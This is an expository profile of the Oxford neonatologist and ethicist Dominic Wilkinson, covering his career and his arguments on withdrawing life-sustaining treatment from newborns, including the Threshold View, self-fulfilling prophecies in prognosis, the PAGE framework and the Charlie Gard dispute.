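# Dominic Wilkinson: neonatologist and Oxford professor of medical ethics

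## Medical training, doctorate and posts

Dominic Wilkinson treats critically ill newborn babies and writes about the ethics of making decisions for them. He is a consultant neonatologist at the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford. At the University of Oxford, he is Professor of Medical Ethics and a senior research fellow of Jesus College. He is also Deputy Director and Director of People at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, a centre for practical ethics until recently called the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. The institute credits him with more than 250 academic articles on the ethics of treating seriously ill adults, children and newborns. In recent years he has also co-written papers on the use of AI in medical consent and in decisions for patients who cannot decide for themselves.

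### Training, doctorate and Adelaide

Wilkinson's university profiles concentrate on his present posts. They name neither his medical school nor the hospitals where he trained as a specialist, and no reliable public source supplies either. An old author note on the Portobello Bookshop's page for *Medical Ethics and Law*, one of his textbooks, adds a little: he has worked in neonatal, paediatric and adult intensive care. (There is a detailed public record of training for another Oxford neonatologist with the same surname, but All Souls College's *Professor Andrew Wilkinson* concerns an older man, who left medical school in Birmingham in 1968.)

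The earliest dated records of Wilkinson's career are from Melbourne. He was at the Mercy Hospital for Women in July 2005, when the *Journal of Medical Ethics* received his paper *Is it in the best interests of an intellectually disabled infant to die?* (2006). A year later, the medical news service HealthDay reported in *Deaths in Neonatal Intensive Care Drop Over Two Decades* that he was at the city's Royal Children's Hospital and was lead author of a study of how many babies died in its intensive care unit and from what causes. The first paper is moral philosophy, the second is an audit of hospital records, and he has continued to produce both kinds of work.

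Wilkinson received his doctorate (DPhil) from Oxford in 2010, as a member of Green Templeton College. His thesis, *Ethical issues in the use of magnetic resonance imaging of the brain*, deals with how far a scan should guide the decision to go on treating babies who suffered brain injury from lack of oxygen around birth. The university's archive lists it under the Nuffield Department of Population Health and links it to two research groups, the Ethox Centre and the Oxford Uehiro Centre.

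A short postdoctoral post at Oxford followed, from July to December 2010. The dates come from the University of Oxford's *Critical decisions*, a case study that the university submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that grades British university research. Universities write these documents to win credit, so the dates deserve more trust than the praise. During those six months Wilkinson submitted a paper on when doctors may stop treating a disabled newborn, which appeared in 2011, and finished a first draft of his book *Death or Disability?*

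From 2011 to 2013 he worked in Adelaide as a consultant neonatologist at the Women's and Children's Hospital and Associate Professor of Neonatal Medicine and Bioethics at the University of Adelaide. He kept a link to Oxford as a senior research associate of the Uehiro Centre. *Parents' views critical at the end of a child's life* (2013), the University of Adelaide's press release for the book, lists his base as the Robinson Institute, in the university's school of paediatrics and reproductive health.

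His Australian grants were partly for clinical research. Research Data Australia's *A/Pr Dominic Wilkinson* lists him as principal investigator of a project on brain imaging, prognosis and ethics around the time of birth, funded by the National Health and Medical Research Council, the country's main public funder of medical research. It also lists him as a participant in two purely clinical studies. One was a randomised trial of whether magnesium sulphate, given to women at risk of giving birth between 30 and 34 weeks, protects their children from death or cerebral palsy. The other examined whether lactoferrin, a protein from cow's milk, reduces deaths and illness among babies of very low birthweight.

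### Return to Oxford

Wilkinson rejoined Oxford in December 2013 and became Director of Medical Ethics at its Uehiro Centre. From 2015 to 2019, he held a £240,000 research fellowship for health professionals from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, to study rationing in newborn intensive care. He had already written about this with the philosopher Julian Savulescu, an Oxford colleague and regular co-author. In *Disability, discrimination and death* (2014), they asked whether a health system could justifiably ration life-saving treatment for disabled newborns.

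He was at different times Editor and Associate Editor of the *Journal of Medical Ethics* from 2011 to 2018, starting while he was still in Adelaide. He has also held a visiting chair in Singapore, which NUS Medicine's *Dominic Wilkinson* names as the Toh Chin Chye professorship in molecular biology and medicine. He has kept his connections with Singapore and Melbourne. *Wish to die trying to live* (Wellesley, Wilkinson and Moore, 2025) lists his affiliations as the Oxford institute, the John Radcliffe, the National University of Singapore, and two Melbourne institutions, Monash University and the Murdoch Children's Research Institute.

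His best-known book is *Death or Disability? The 'Carmentis Machine' and Decision-Making for Critically Ill Children* (2013), which he wrote alone. John Lantos, reviewing it in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, called it "the best book of the decade in bioethics". He and Savulescu wrote *Ethics, Conflict and Medical Treatment for Children* (2018), about disagreement between parents and doctors. It won the President's Award at that year's British Medical Association book awards. The third edition of the textbook *Medical Ethics and Law* came out in 2019, and the edited volume *Pandemic Ethics* in 2023.

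His pandemic work grew out of his work on rationing. Exaly lists papers of his from 2021 on who should be vaccinated first, immunity passports, and how to divide ventilators between regions. In *Past the peak of the pandemic*, a recorded interview from the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, he proposed a way to prioritise patients without Covid-19 whose treatment had been delayed.

Throughout his career, Wilkinson's publications have drawn on both his hospital and university jobs. A European guideline on resuscitating newborns tops Exaly's 2024 list of his publications by citations, followed by a framework for deciding when to limit treatment in dying children and a review of a method of breathing support for premature babies. "Utilitarianism and the pandemic" is fifth. His talks are similarly varied. OxTalks, the university's events listing, shows that he spoke alongside hospital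 doctors at a session for the John Radcliffe's intensive care and renal units in February 2017, and gave a seminar in May 2018 on the lessons of controversial cases in medical ethics. He also used his clinical title, "Consultant Neonatologist", to sign a blog post on whether it is wrong to lie to a chatbot.

### Newborn intensive care

Newborn intensive care units treat babies who cannot stay alive without constant medical help. Some were born months early, and others have malformations, genetic disorders, severe infections or brain injuries from birth. They are kept on ventilators and drips while they grow or heal, and most go home. In *End-of-life care over four decades in a quaternary neonatal intensive care unit*, Barry, Prentice and Wilkinson (2022) repeated an audit that Wilkinson had published in 2006. They reported 88 deaths among 2,084 admissions between July 2017 and June 2020 at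 the Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne, whose 36-bed unit specialises in complicated surgical and medical cases. The death rate was 4.2%, compared with 9.7% in the mid-1980s.

Of those 88 babies, 80 died after a decision to withdraw or limit treatment. Withdrawing treatment means stopping a life-sustaining treatment, and withholding it means not starting one. Most of the deaths followed a decision because machines can postpone death without curing the illness. When a baby on a ventilator has no prospect of recovery, somebody has to decide whether to switch it off or wait for the baby's heart to stop.

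In *Sleep softly*, Wilkinson (2020) describes a conversation from his own practice with the parents of a baby he calls Hal, who was a few days old and dying of severe cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. Hal's father had searched the internet and proposed a ventilator, then a heart-lung bypass machine, then a transplant. He had also found experimental treatments being tested in mice. The transplant team had already judged that Hal had no realistic chance of a new heart, and would not consider him for the bypass machine either. A ventilator would have prolonged his life by hours or days. Following advice from American cancer and palliative care doctors, Wilkinson asked each parent what they were hoping for. The father hoped that his son would recover. When Wilkinson gently pressed the mother, she said that she also hoped to hold him and take him home, and that he was not suffering.

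Most of the recent Melbourne deaths resembled Hal's. In 61 of the 80 cases the doctors thought the baby would almost certainly have died even with full treatment, and in the other 19 they could not tell. They expected none of the babies to survive with continued treatment, compared with 17 of the 132 who died in 1985–87. These figures come from one highly specialised hospital and are unusual. Barry and colleagues note that earlier studies in Europe and the United States mostly found that between 38% and 72% of deaths followed withdrawal of treatment, and suggest that Melbourne's higher share may reflect both how sick its patients are and the values of its families and staff.

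Elsewhere, decisions to limit treatment have more often depended on the child's expected quality of life. Wilkinson and Savulescu cite research from Australia, northern Europe and the United States in which this concern motivated between a third and a half of such decisions. These babies might well survive if kept on the ventilator, perhaps with severe disability. Most of Wilkinson's philosophical work on newborns is about them, because the medical facts alone do not determine what to do.

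The choice can also come before treatment starts. Doctors have long spoken of a "grey zone" for extremely premature babies, meaning births at the weeks of pregnancy when the results of treatment are very uncertain. According to the editors' summary of Wilkinson's *Who should decide for critically ill neonates and how?*, parents in this zone may choose either resuscitation or palliative care, which aims to keep the baby comfortable.

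### Best interests and the courts

When an adult has lost the capacity to decide, doctors and relatives can ask what that person would have chosen, which lawyers and ethicists call substituted judgement. This method cannot be used for a newborn, who has never had a view about anything medical. English law instead uses the standard of best interests, meaning what would be best for that child overall. *Worth living or worth dying?*, a study of public attitudes to these decisions, quotes a legal description of best interests that includes "medical, emotional and all other welfare issues", seen from the assumed point of view of the child.

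Parents and doctors usually reach agreement without a judge. In the recent Melbourne group, 19 of the 80 families at first refused to stop treatment, but all 19 later agreed. In England, a dispute that remains unresolved can go to the High Court, where a judge decides what is in the child's best interests rather than simply checking whether the doctors or the parents have acted reasonably.

Wilkinson's work has most clearly reached the courts through guidelines that doctors wrote for other doctors. No statute sets out when life-sustaining treatment may stop, and judges have quoted these guidelines while developing the law case by case. Wilkinson belonged to the group that in 2015 revised the guidelines of the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, the professional body for children's doctors. The University of Oxford counts 13 later cases that cite them, which is good evidence of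 the guidelines' influence but weaker evidence of his own, since a committee wrote them.

One of the 13 was the case of Alfie Evans, a Liverpool infant with a degenerative brain disease who went onto a ventilator in December 2016. His parents and doctors disagreed for more than a year. Mr Justice Hayden quoted the 2015 guidelines in his judgment. The hospital withdrew intensive care in April 2018, and Alfie died five days later. Courts do not always side with the hospital. In 2019 the High Court found for the parents of Tafida Raqeeb, a five-year-old with severe brain damage, as Wilkinson reported on the day of the judgment.

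Cases like these are hard partly because a child with very little awareness may feel neither much pleasure nor much pain. *Raqeeb, Haastrup and Evans*, an analysis of three such disputes, points out that weighing one against the other then gives no clear answer, and the argument moves on to dignity or the value of a peaceful death. English judges faced the same difficulty in the case of Tony Bland, a teenager left in a persistent vegetative state by the Hillsborough football stadium disaster of 1989. Four years later his doctors asked the courts for permission to stop the treatment keeping him alive, and the evidence was that he could sense nothing. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Hoffmann rejected the idea that people have interests only in what they can consciously experience. He thought a person could have an interest in a dignified death without being able to experience it. *Raqeeb,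 Haastrup and Evans* calls that assumption contestable, and anyone who thinks well-being consists only of experiences will have to reject it.

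## Predicting a newborn's future and deciding when to stop treatment

Hypoxic-ischaemic encephalopathy is a brain injury caused by a lack of oxygen around birth. A baby with this injury may spend the first days of life on a ventilator. Some die despite treatment, and many survivors have disabilities. An MRI scan gives doctors an early idea of how severe the disability will be. If the scan looks bad, doctors and parents have to decide whether to keep the ventilator on, and the decision usually depends on the outlook for the brain. In *End-of-life circumstances and unanticipated deaths in a neonatal intensive care unit*, an audit of one unit, that outlook was the main argument in 12 of 13 decisions to limit treatment after this injury.

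In his doctoral thesis on these scans, Wilkinson complained that earlier MRI research had neglected the most important practical question, so doctors were unsure what to do with the results. He thought the existing guidelines on withdrawing treatment were too vague to use, gave parents little real say in the decision, and gave no weight to anyone's interests except the baby's.

His proposed guideline relies on the idea of a "Restricted Life". If doctors predict severe cognitive impairment or very severe physical impairment, parents may ask them to withdraw or continue treatment. The threshold is higher for physical impairment, so a scan suggesting that a child would think normally but never walk would presumably not meet it.

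### The Carmentis machine

In *Death or Disability?* Wilkinson begins by imagining a machine that predicts a newborn's future perfectly, a modern version of the prophetess Carmentis, whom Roman parents are supposed to have consulted. He does this because he thinks nobody can work out how to decide under uncertainty without first knowing how to decide when the prognosis is certain.

In a review of *Death or Disability?*, Kelleher explains that the machine gives a clear picture of the child's future physical and cognitive impairments but does not show how much pain or suffering will come with them. It also cannot determine whether such a life would be good for the child.

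Suppose the machine forecasts that a baby will never speak, walk or feed herself. Some guidelines would have doctors ask whether her life would be intolerable. Wilkinson finds this test vague. He also finds it paradoxical, because beyond a certain point, more severe cognitive impairment may make a life more tolerable by leaving the child less able to suffer. The other common method is to weigh the benefits of the child's life against its burdens. He doubts that anyone can do this objectively, since two people who agree about every impairment may still weigh them differently.

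In his review of *Death or Disability?*, Lantos argues that certainty about a newborn's future would make these decisions harder, although most people expect the opposite. Doctors and parents would have to spell out what makes a life worth living, which they can now avoid by pointing to the uncertain prognosis. Some decisions that seem acceptable today might look wrong if everyone knew exactly how the child would turn out.

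### The Threshold View

Wilkinson developed his own answer before the book, presenting it at an Oxford seminar in June 2009 and publishing it in the *American Journal of Bioethics* in 2011. It starts from a scale of well-being on which zero is the point where the good and bad things in a person's future exactly balance. Above zero, the life is worth living for the person who lives it, and below zero it is not. Under what he takes to be the prevailing view, which he calls the Zero Line View, doctors may withdraw treatment only from a baby whose predicted life falls below zero.

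However, people who care for severely impaired children and adults generally do not think that those in their care would be better off dead. If they are right, many of the babies whom doctors now allow to die would have had lives above zero, so either those decisions are wrong or the threshold for letting a baby die is. Wilkinson (2009), in *A life worth giving*, concludes that the threshold is wrong. His Threshold View moves it slightly above zero, so that parents and doctors may let a baby die whose life would be only just worth living.

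The first of his four arguments is that the duty to keep a newborn alive weakens when the baby's predicted well-being is very low. He draws on the ethics of conception, where many people think it reasonable to avoid having a child whose life would be barely worth living. He thinks something similar holds for newborns, and that a life can be worth living without being "a life worth giving".

The obvious reply is that the newborn already exists and has something to lose. In the book Wilkinson answers with a theory from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, on which the strength of someone's interest in staying alive depends largely on their psychological connection to their own future. A newborn has very little. To estimate how much less a newborn has at stake than an older child, Wilkinson imagines a single donor heart:

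| Six-year-old would gain | Newborn would gain | If the heart should go to | Then the newborn's interest is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 years | 50 years | the six-year-old | less than half as strong |
| 1 year | 50 years | the newborn | more than a fiftieth as strong |

Kelleher doubts the second row shows this. We might favour the newborn simply because 50 years of life is a much greater good than one year, however weak the baby's own interest is. This objection seems right, and it leaves the size of the discount very uncertain. Wilkinson needs only the more modest claim that a newborn's interest is weaker than an older child's, but anyone who thinks death is as bad for a baby as for a six-year-old will reject even that.

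His second argument starts from the mistakes doctors can make when they are unsure whether a life will fall above or below zero. They may keep alive a child whose life is not worth living, or let one die whose life would have been slightly good. Wilkinson thinks the first mistake is worse because that child has to live through the suffering. If so, it makes sense to set the line a little above zero, as a margin for error.

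*The self-fulfilling prophecy in intensive care* (Wilkinson, 2009) includes a calculation that shows how value judgements affect such a choice. It gives death now a value of 0 and survival without impairment a value of 1. If continued treatment carries a 10% chance of severe impairment, valued at −0.5, and a 10% chance of death after a long stay in hospital, valued at −0.3, the expected harm is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. Withdrawal is then the better choice if the chance of unimpaired survival is below 8%. This result depends heavily on the −0.5. Someone who thinks severe impairment is better than death would give it a positive value, and continuing would then look much better.

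The third argument is that when people can reasonably disagree about whether a life is worth living, the parents should largely make the decision. The fourth is that caring for a very impaired child can affect the rest of the family so much that the family's interests outweigh the small benefit to the child. The book quotes one family who never stopped feeling overwhelmed by their daughter's capacity for love, and another parent who was horrified at how easily she could imagine killing her child.

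By 2013 Wilkinson had added a second threshold. Doctors must treat above the upper threshold and must stop below the lower one, while parents have broad discretion in between. He admits that he does not know exactly where either threshold should be, and suggests that legislation and hospital ethics committees could help decide.

### Objections to the Threshold View

The most serious objection is that the view treats disability as a reason to let someone die. In a review of *Death or Disability?* sympathetic to Catholic ethics, Matthews accuses Wilkinson of treating disability as worse than death when it is "another way of living a human life". Matthews also thinks Wilkinson is too ready to dismiss carers who say that a severely impaired life is good. Wilkinson does argue that carers can be biased and that the most profoundly impaired people cannot tell us what they think. But the same lack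 of evidence should make doctors equally cautious about concluding that such a life is bad.

Matthews also claims that a baby with severe cognitive impairment could never rise above the lower threshold, so doctors would have to stop treatment whatever the parents wanted. This seems to conflict with the thesis, which says that parents may choose to continue treatment when a baby has severe cognitive impairment.

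Wilkinson responds to the charge of discrimination by arguing that not all differences in treatment are unjust. He tests this by asking whether the family's interests could also justify letting a baby die because of its sex. He thinks not, because a severely impaired child would need far more of its parents' time, money and energy "even in a perfectly just society", whereas a child's sex would not create this extra need. Lantos points out that we do not live in such a society. Some of the burden on these families comes from poor public support, and it is troubling if a baby's chance of treatment depends on that.

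*A Life Worth Sustaining?* recalls a case that strengthens the objection. Baby Doe, an American newborn, had Down syndrome and a blocked gullet. The obstetrician testified that the child could not have even a minimally adequate quality of life. Other doctors disagreed, but the parents refused surgery. Few doctors would now say this about Down syndrome, but today's predictions may contain prejudices that are just as hard to see. The paper nevertheless concludes that this danger makes a threshold more necessary, because whoever decides should have to explain the basis for the decision.

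Chen and Chen (2011), in *A Moderate Zero Line Approach*, want to do without thresholds. They object that parents could ask to withdraw treatment because they would receive a large sum of money when the baby dies, and the Threshold View seems to permit this as long as the predicted life is restricted enough. They would instead require stronger reasons for withdrawing treatment the better the child's life is likely to be, and stronger reasons for continuing it the worse that life is likely to be. They add that a threshold doesn't help when a mother and father disagree, since it permits both choices. Wilkinson's own example of RB, a 13-month-old who depended on a ventilator, supports this point, since his parents disagreed about whether to let him die. But requiring good reasons in every case gives doctors little guidance, and different doctors will accept different reasons. A hospital could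 also keep the threshold and still refuse requests made from a corrupt motive.

Wilkinson partly accepts two further criticisms. He agrees that the exact position of the line is in one sense arbitrary, though he thinks it defensible, and that the view implies treating newborns differently from other patients.

Public opinion gives him mixed support. He co-authored *Worth living or worth dying?*, a survey led by Claudia Brick in which 130 people in Britain judged six cases of severely ill infants. For an infant with minimal awareness and mild pleasures, 52% thought that doctors could permissibly either continue or withdraw treatment, which fits a view with a wide middle zone. However, when respondents thought that a life had some benefit, they judged in 80% of cases that doctors were obliged to continue, which is much closer to the Zero Line View. Respondents were asked to ignore the effects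 on the family, so the survey left out one of his main arguments.

### The window of opportunity

Waiting is a natural response to uncertainty because predictions improve with time, but the baby's body may recover before doctors know enough about the brain. Wilkinson's *The window of opportunity* (2009) examines this problem in babies with early brain injury.

In a hypothetical case, a baby needs a ventilator on day three, and a scan suggests severe disability but could be wrong. The doctors could let her die by switching off the ventilator. By day fourteen they are nearly certain of the disability, but she is breathing without help, so that option is gone. If active euthanasia is illegal, she will probably survive with the impairment. Parents may therefore feel pressed to decide early, on weaker evidence, because they will not get the same choice again.

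Wilkinson used decision theory to model the timing of tests, varying their accuracy and the value placed on each outcome to see when an early test would be better than a late one. The best time differs between families, because parents who most fear losing a child who would have done well have reason to wait, while those who most fear survival with profound impairment have reason to test early.

He suggests that better early tests would reduce the drawbacks of deciding early, and that doctors could reconsider what counts as a treatment they may stop. Many severely impaired children need tube feeding long after they leave the ventilator, and in the book he argues that withdrawing it later is, other things equal, little different morally from withdrawing intensive care early. This would allow more time to decide, but many parents would find it very distressing. Kelleher cites the paediatrician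 Norman Fost, who asks whether all early feeding is "artificial", since other people have to feed every newborn. Matthews objects that withdrawing food and water in these cases aims at death, and Wilkinson accepts that death is intended.

There is also evidence for waiting before withdrawing treatment. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments in patients*, a review of research on severe brain injury, cites a study in which 14.5% of people who arrived with the lowest possible score on the standard coma scale had a favourable outcome six months later. The review also notes that the Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours before withdrawing treatment. These figures do not transfer directly to newborns, but predicting outcomes for babies has its own difficulties. *Should Clinically Assisted Hydration and Nutrition Ever Be Withdrawn for a Neonate*,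 which discusses the Threshold View, points out that infant brains are more adaptable and that the extent of an impairment often takes a long time to show.

### Self-fulfilling prophecies

Deciding early also damages the evidence that later doctors will rely on. Wilkinson defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that independently makes the predicted outcome more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the idea, was describing false predictions, such as a groundless rumour that a bank is failing, which causes a run on it. In intensive care, a forecast of death usually has some truth in it, and acting on it makes death more likely still.

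Here is an invented example. A hundred babies have the same worrying pattern on a brain scan. Doctors withdraw treatment from 80 of them, and all 80 die. Recorded mortality is now at least 80%, whatever the pattern really means. If the 20 babies who stay on treatment are typical of the hundred, the figures come out like this:

| Deaths if doctors had treated all 100 | Deaths the hospital records |
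| --- | --- |
| 20 | 84 |
| 50 | 90 |
| 95 | 99 |

In the first row, the scan predicts death poorly, and 64 babies die who would have lived. But the hospital's records show 84% mortality, so a doctor who reads them next year may withdraw treatment from even more babies.

Researchers cannot easily get around this. They could treat every baby and count the survivors, but if most are likely to die, that means prolonging many deaths and overriding families' wishes. Assigning babies to withdrawal at random would be worse. They could also hide a new test's results from the treating doctors, but Wilkinson looked at a review of tests for adults in a coma after oxygen loss and found that only 6 of its 17 studies had done so. Even with the results hidden, doctors might withdraw treatment because of other signs that accompany a bad result.

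Babies whose parents insist on treatment provide some evidence, but they may not be typical. In one large American study of extremely premature babies, the ventilated babies were heavier and less premature than the rest.

Another problem with predicting disability is that nobody can check the prediction if the baby dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the adult case of Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His family and doctors withdraw treatment because they expect him to have a very poor quality of life. The decision may be reasonable, but if the prognosis was mistaken, nobody will find out. Studies that treat "death or severe disability" as a single outcome make this problem worse because they count each such death as a correct prediction.

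Wilkinson does not conclude that doctors should stop acting on predictions. He imagines patients who have a 1% chance of surviving if treatment continues, which would mean a long and unpleasant stay in hospital. If only one family in ten chooses to continue, survival across the group falls to 0.1%. The prediction has lowered survival, but the families have not chosen badly. Doctors can only act on the evidence they have, and a decision may be right on that evidence even if the patient would have lived. This argument works well when the 1% estimate is reliable, but it is much less reassuring in the first row of the table above, where the evidence itself is wrong.

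Wilkinson therefore advises researchers to keep the results of unproven tests out of treatment decisions where they can, to study other predictors alongside those tests, and to follow and report separately the patients who continue treatment despite a poor prognosis. He also advises doctors talking to parents to distinguish the chance of survival with full treatment from the survival rate in a group where many patients had treatment withdrawn. For example, parents whose baby is likely to be born at 22 or 23 weeks may be told that no baby so young has ever survived at their hospital, but not that the hospital has never tried to save one.

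### Extremely premature babies and the PAGE framework

Doctors have long used weeks of pregnancy to predict how these babies will fare. In his 2016 chapter on the grey zone, Wilkinson shows how crude this is with two invented mothers, Mary and Louise, both in labour at 24 weeks and 4 days. Mary is carrying a well-grown girl of about 750 grams and has had steroids to help prepare the baby for birth. Louise is carrying a boy of about 550 grams and has had no steroids. Neither mother wants doctors to resuscitate. An American calculator puts the chance of survival with active treatment at 78% for the girl and 31% for the boy. If they survive, the chance of mild or no impairment is about two in three for her and 30% for him. Under guidelines based on weeks alone, both babies fall in the same grey zone and both mothers can refuse resuscitation.

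If doctors judge every case individually, though, a baby's treatment could depend on who is on duty. The American Academy of Pediatrics took this approach in 2009, advising resuscitation where a good outcome was "reasonably likely", but it did not say what counted as good or likely. When researchers asked 100 British doctors what they would do for a baby at 23 weeks whose mother wanted comfort care only, 55% would not resuscitate, 39% would if the baby was in good condition at birth, and 6% would if there was any sign of life.

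Wilkinson's alternative is the PAGE framework, short for "Prognosis Average Gestation Equivalent". It converts a baby's prognosis into the gestational age at which an average baby would have the same outlook. Mary's daughter would count as older than her true age and Louise's son as younger. Doctors can then keep their boundaries in weeks while taking weight, sex and steroids into account. The framework does not show where those boundaries should be, which remains a question about values.

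The University of Oxford's impact case study credits Wilkinson with bringing these ideas into official guidance. According to the case study, he was lead author of South Australia's first guideline on resuscitating extremely premature babies, published in 2013 and revised in 2019, and both this guideline and a later one in Queensland used PAGE. In the Philippines he surveyed newborn specialists in 2018, ran a consensus workshop in 2019 and wrote the first draft of a national guideline. He is first author of the published version, according to the publication list in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Medical Ethics*. Resources there are limited, and in his book he accepts that scarcity can justify stopping treatment at a higher level of well-being than would be acceptable in a rich country.

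His part in the British guidance is harder to measure. In October 2019, the British Association of Perinatal Medicine published a new framework that allowed active treatment for some babies at 22 weeks, which earlier guidance had advised against. According to Oxford, Wilkinson belonged to the working group and wrote key sections, especially on relating decisions to prognosis. Oxford cites a letter from the association's president praising his "enormous contribution". It also claims that the framework's ethical principles were based on his research, but does not say that the framework uses PAGE.

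*Perinatal optimisation for periviable birth and outcomes*, a separate study of births from 2018 to 2021, confirms that the British framework takes account of individual factors that improve a baby's chances, but it does not show who included them. Of the babies born at 22 weeks who died, 55% died within 72 hours and 75% within ten days. The study presents this as support for a trial of intensive care, because doctors often learn quite soon whether a baby will survive. They may have to wait much longer to learn how disabled a survivor will be.

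## When parents and doctors disagree

Parents and doctors can accept the same prognosis and still disagree about what to do. In a Dutch study of 147 newborns who died after a decision to limit treatment, doctors reported conflict with the parents in 18 cases, all of which ended in agreement. Wilkinson and Savulescu (2018) cite this study in *Ethics, conflict and medical treatment for children*, but they focus on the few disputes that do not end in agreement. They found five that reached the English courts in the first half of 2017, the fifth of which was about Charlie Gard, and the judges sided with the doctors in all five.

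### The Charlie Gard case

Charlie was born in London in August 2016 and seemed healthy. Within weeks his muscles were weakening, and he was soon on a ventilator at Great Ormond Street, a specialist children's hospital. He had a form of mitochondrial DNA depletion syndrome, a genetic disease that deprives cells of energy. Doctors had reported his form in only 15 other babies, all of whom had died within a few months.

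His mother, Connie Yates, found nucleoside therapy online. It supplies the building blocks that cells need to make mitochondrial DNA. Michio Hirano, a neurologist in New York, and other experts had given it to 18 patients with a milder form of the disease. All were still alive, and some had grown stronger. Nobody had tried it on Charlie's form, even in animals. Hirano told the hospital that there was a theoretical reason to think it could help but no direct evidence.

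Great Ormond Street was at first willing to try, and its specialist began arranging approval. But Charlie had started having seizures in December, and a recording of his brain's electrical activity on 10 January 2017 convinced the doctors that the disease had severely affected it. Three days later they told his parents they would not go ahead. The parents began raising £1.2 million to take him to the United States. In February the hospital asked the High Court for permission to withdraw ventilation.

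Mr Justice Francis ruled for the hospital on 11 April. He applied the best interests test, under which English judges consider the parents' wishes only where they show what the relationship is worth to the child. Everyone, including the parents, agreed that Charlie's quality of life was too poor to justify keeping him alive unless it could improve. The judge accepted the medical evidence that nucleoside therapy would not improve it. Hirano himself had conceded that improvement was very unlikely, though he would not rule it out. The judge also insisted that the case was not about money.

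On appeal, the parents' lawyers argued that a court should overrule parents only if their plan risks significant harm to the child, which is the standard for taking a child into care. The Court of Appeal rejected this test and added that Francis would probably have reached the same decision under it. The Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights left his ruling in place. In July, after the Pope and President Trump voiced support for the family, the hospital took new evidence back to the High Court. Scans then showed that Charlie's muscles were too badly damaged for the treatment to work. His parents gave up their case on 24 July, and he died four days later, aged 11 months.

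### Wilkinson and Savulescu on opposite sides

Wilkinson and Savulescu had worked together for more than a decade, but they disagreed publicly about Charlie. In blog posts and a pair of editorials in *The Lancet* in 2017, Savulescu argued for a trial of the treatment and Wilkinson argued against it. Each then set out his case more fully in an appendix to the book.

Savulescu thought that three months of intensive care was justified for a small chance of life, since the alternative was death. Premature babies with poor prospects often spend that long in intensive care, and doctors could have given Charlie Gard painkillers and sedatives. Savulescu also imagined an American baby, Charlie Card, with the same disease. Card's doctors start nucleoside therapy at the first symptoms, keep him deeply sedated, and agree to stop after six months if he is no better. Savulescu thought nobody would call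 this cruel, and concluded that it would have been reasonable to start treating Gard too. The comparison is persuasive about suffering but less so about the chance of success, because Gard was already having seizures by the time his hospital was ready to treat him.

Wilkinson had argued in *Death or Disability?* that doctors may refuse to keep alive a child who has very severe cognitive, physical and sensory impairments together with painful illness or treatment. He thought Charlie met this description. Charlie was paralysed and deaf, could not open his eyes, and may have had little or no awareness. He could not cry or move to show any pain he felt. If he felt nothing, the ventilator did him no harm, but his brain was then probably too damaged for the drug to help.

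Wilkinson also drew on the case of a girl he had cared for, who had been on a ventilator for six months. None of the specialists who reviewed her thought she would survive, but her parents would not agree to withdraw treatment. She became tolerant to many of her painkillers, often seemed to be in pain, and died after more than eight months in the unit.

He then asks what would happen if doctors agreed to every request like the Gards'. If the chance of benefit were 1 in 10,000, then 9,999 children would go through unpleasant treatment for each child it helped. That is a good reason to refuse treatment when the odds are very long, but nobody knew what Charlie's odds were. In July experts put them at 10%, a guess based on the milder disease, which would mean only nine children treated without benefit for each one helped.

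The two men's views on quality of life were closer than their public debate might suggest. Savulescu was inclined to think that the life Charlie could hope for was not worth living, but he knew that many people would disagree, so he would have left the decision to the parents. More than a year later, Wilkinson felt less sure who had been right. He wished that Charlie had received the treatment in January 2017, because even a failed trial could not have been worse than the months of conflict that followed.

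### From consensus to dissensus

Under many professional guidelines, doctors should seek consensus before they withdraw or withhold life-sustaining treatment. *In Favour of Medical Dissensus* (Wilkinson, Truog and Savulescu, 2015) argued that requiring consensus is a mistake. The 2018 book extends this argument to patients whose families want treatment to continue.

Some of the Gard dispute was about facts, such as whether the drug could reach Charlie's brain. But two doctors who agree on all the facts may still disagree about how small a chance justifies months of intensive care, or how much awareness a child needs for life to be good, and another scan will not settle those questions. Doctors also tend to act on their own values. Wilkinson and Savulescu cite an experiment in which 27 doctors interviewed a simulated elderly cancer patient and his wife, who had clear and stable views about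 intensive care. Fewer than half of the doctors treated him as he wished. If the whole team must agree before treatment stops, the most cautious doctor can overrule the family.

"Dissensus" is their word for reasonable disagreement that a fair decision process must accommodate. In practice, it means doctors may offer to limit or provide treatment if at least one specialist supports that choice. That specialist must know the facts, have discussed them properly with colleagues, and be willing to take over the child's care.

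Their example is Sean, a composite of babies treated in Wilkinson's unit, which has ten consultants. Sean needs major surgery for a hole in his diaphragm and has a genetic disorder that may leave him severely disabled. Under a consensus rule, at least five consultants, and perhaps nine or ten, would have to favour palliative care before anyone could suggest it to his parents. Under dissensus, one consultant's support is enough, and the parents then decide.

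This doesn't make every opinion acceptable. The argument draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between pluralism, which holds that several answers can be right and others wrong, and relativism, which holds that no answer is wrong. A doctor with a reasonable view can give reasons for it and would change it if the evidence changed. The view also cannot depend on values that society has considered and rejected, such as the belief that parents should always have the final say or that life must always be prolonged.

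That last condition seems the weakest part of the theory, because it lets majority opinion decide which minority opinions count. Wilkinson and Savulescu accept that a view could be reasonable in Israel, where doctors may not withdraw continuous life support, and unreasonable in Britain. They also disagree about how to apply their test. Wilkinson would give religious reasons some weight, and Savulescu would exclude them. Wilkinson thinks Hirano's opinion was not reasonable, because Hirano did not examine Charlie until July. Savulescu thinks it was, because Hirano had the clinical information and test results. Savulescu and Wilkinson's *Agreeing to disagree about medical treatment for children*, an article for their university, tells readers to "embrace dissensus, not consensus", but somebody still has to judge which disagreements are reasonable.

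### When doctors may refuse

The Australian ethicist Lynn Gillam uses the phrase "zone of parental discretion" for decisions that parents may make even if their choice is not the best one for the child. Wilkinson and Savulescu adopt the idea and say that parents can be overruled if their choice would harm the child, or would harm other patients by using up scarce resources.

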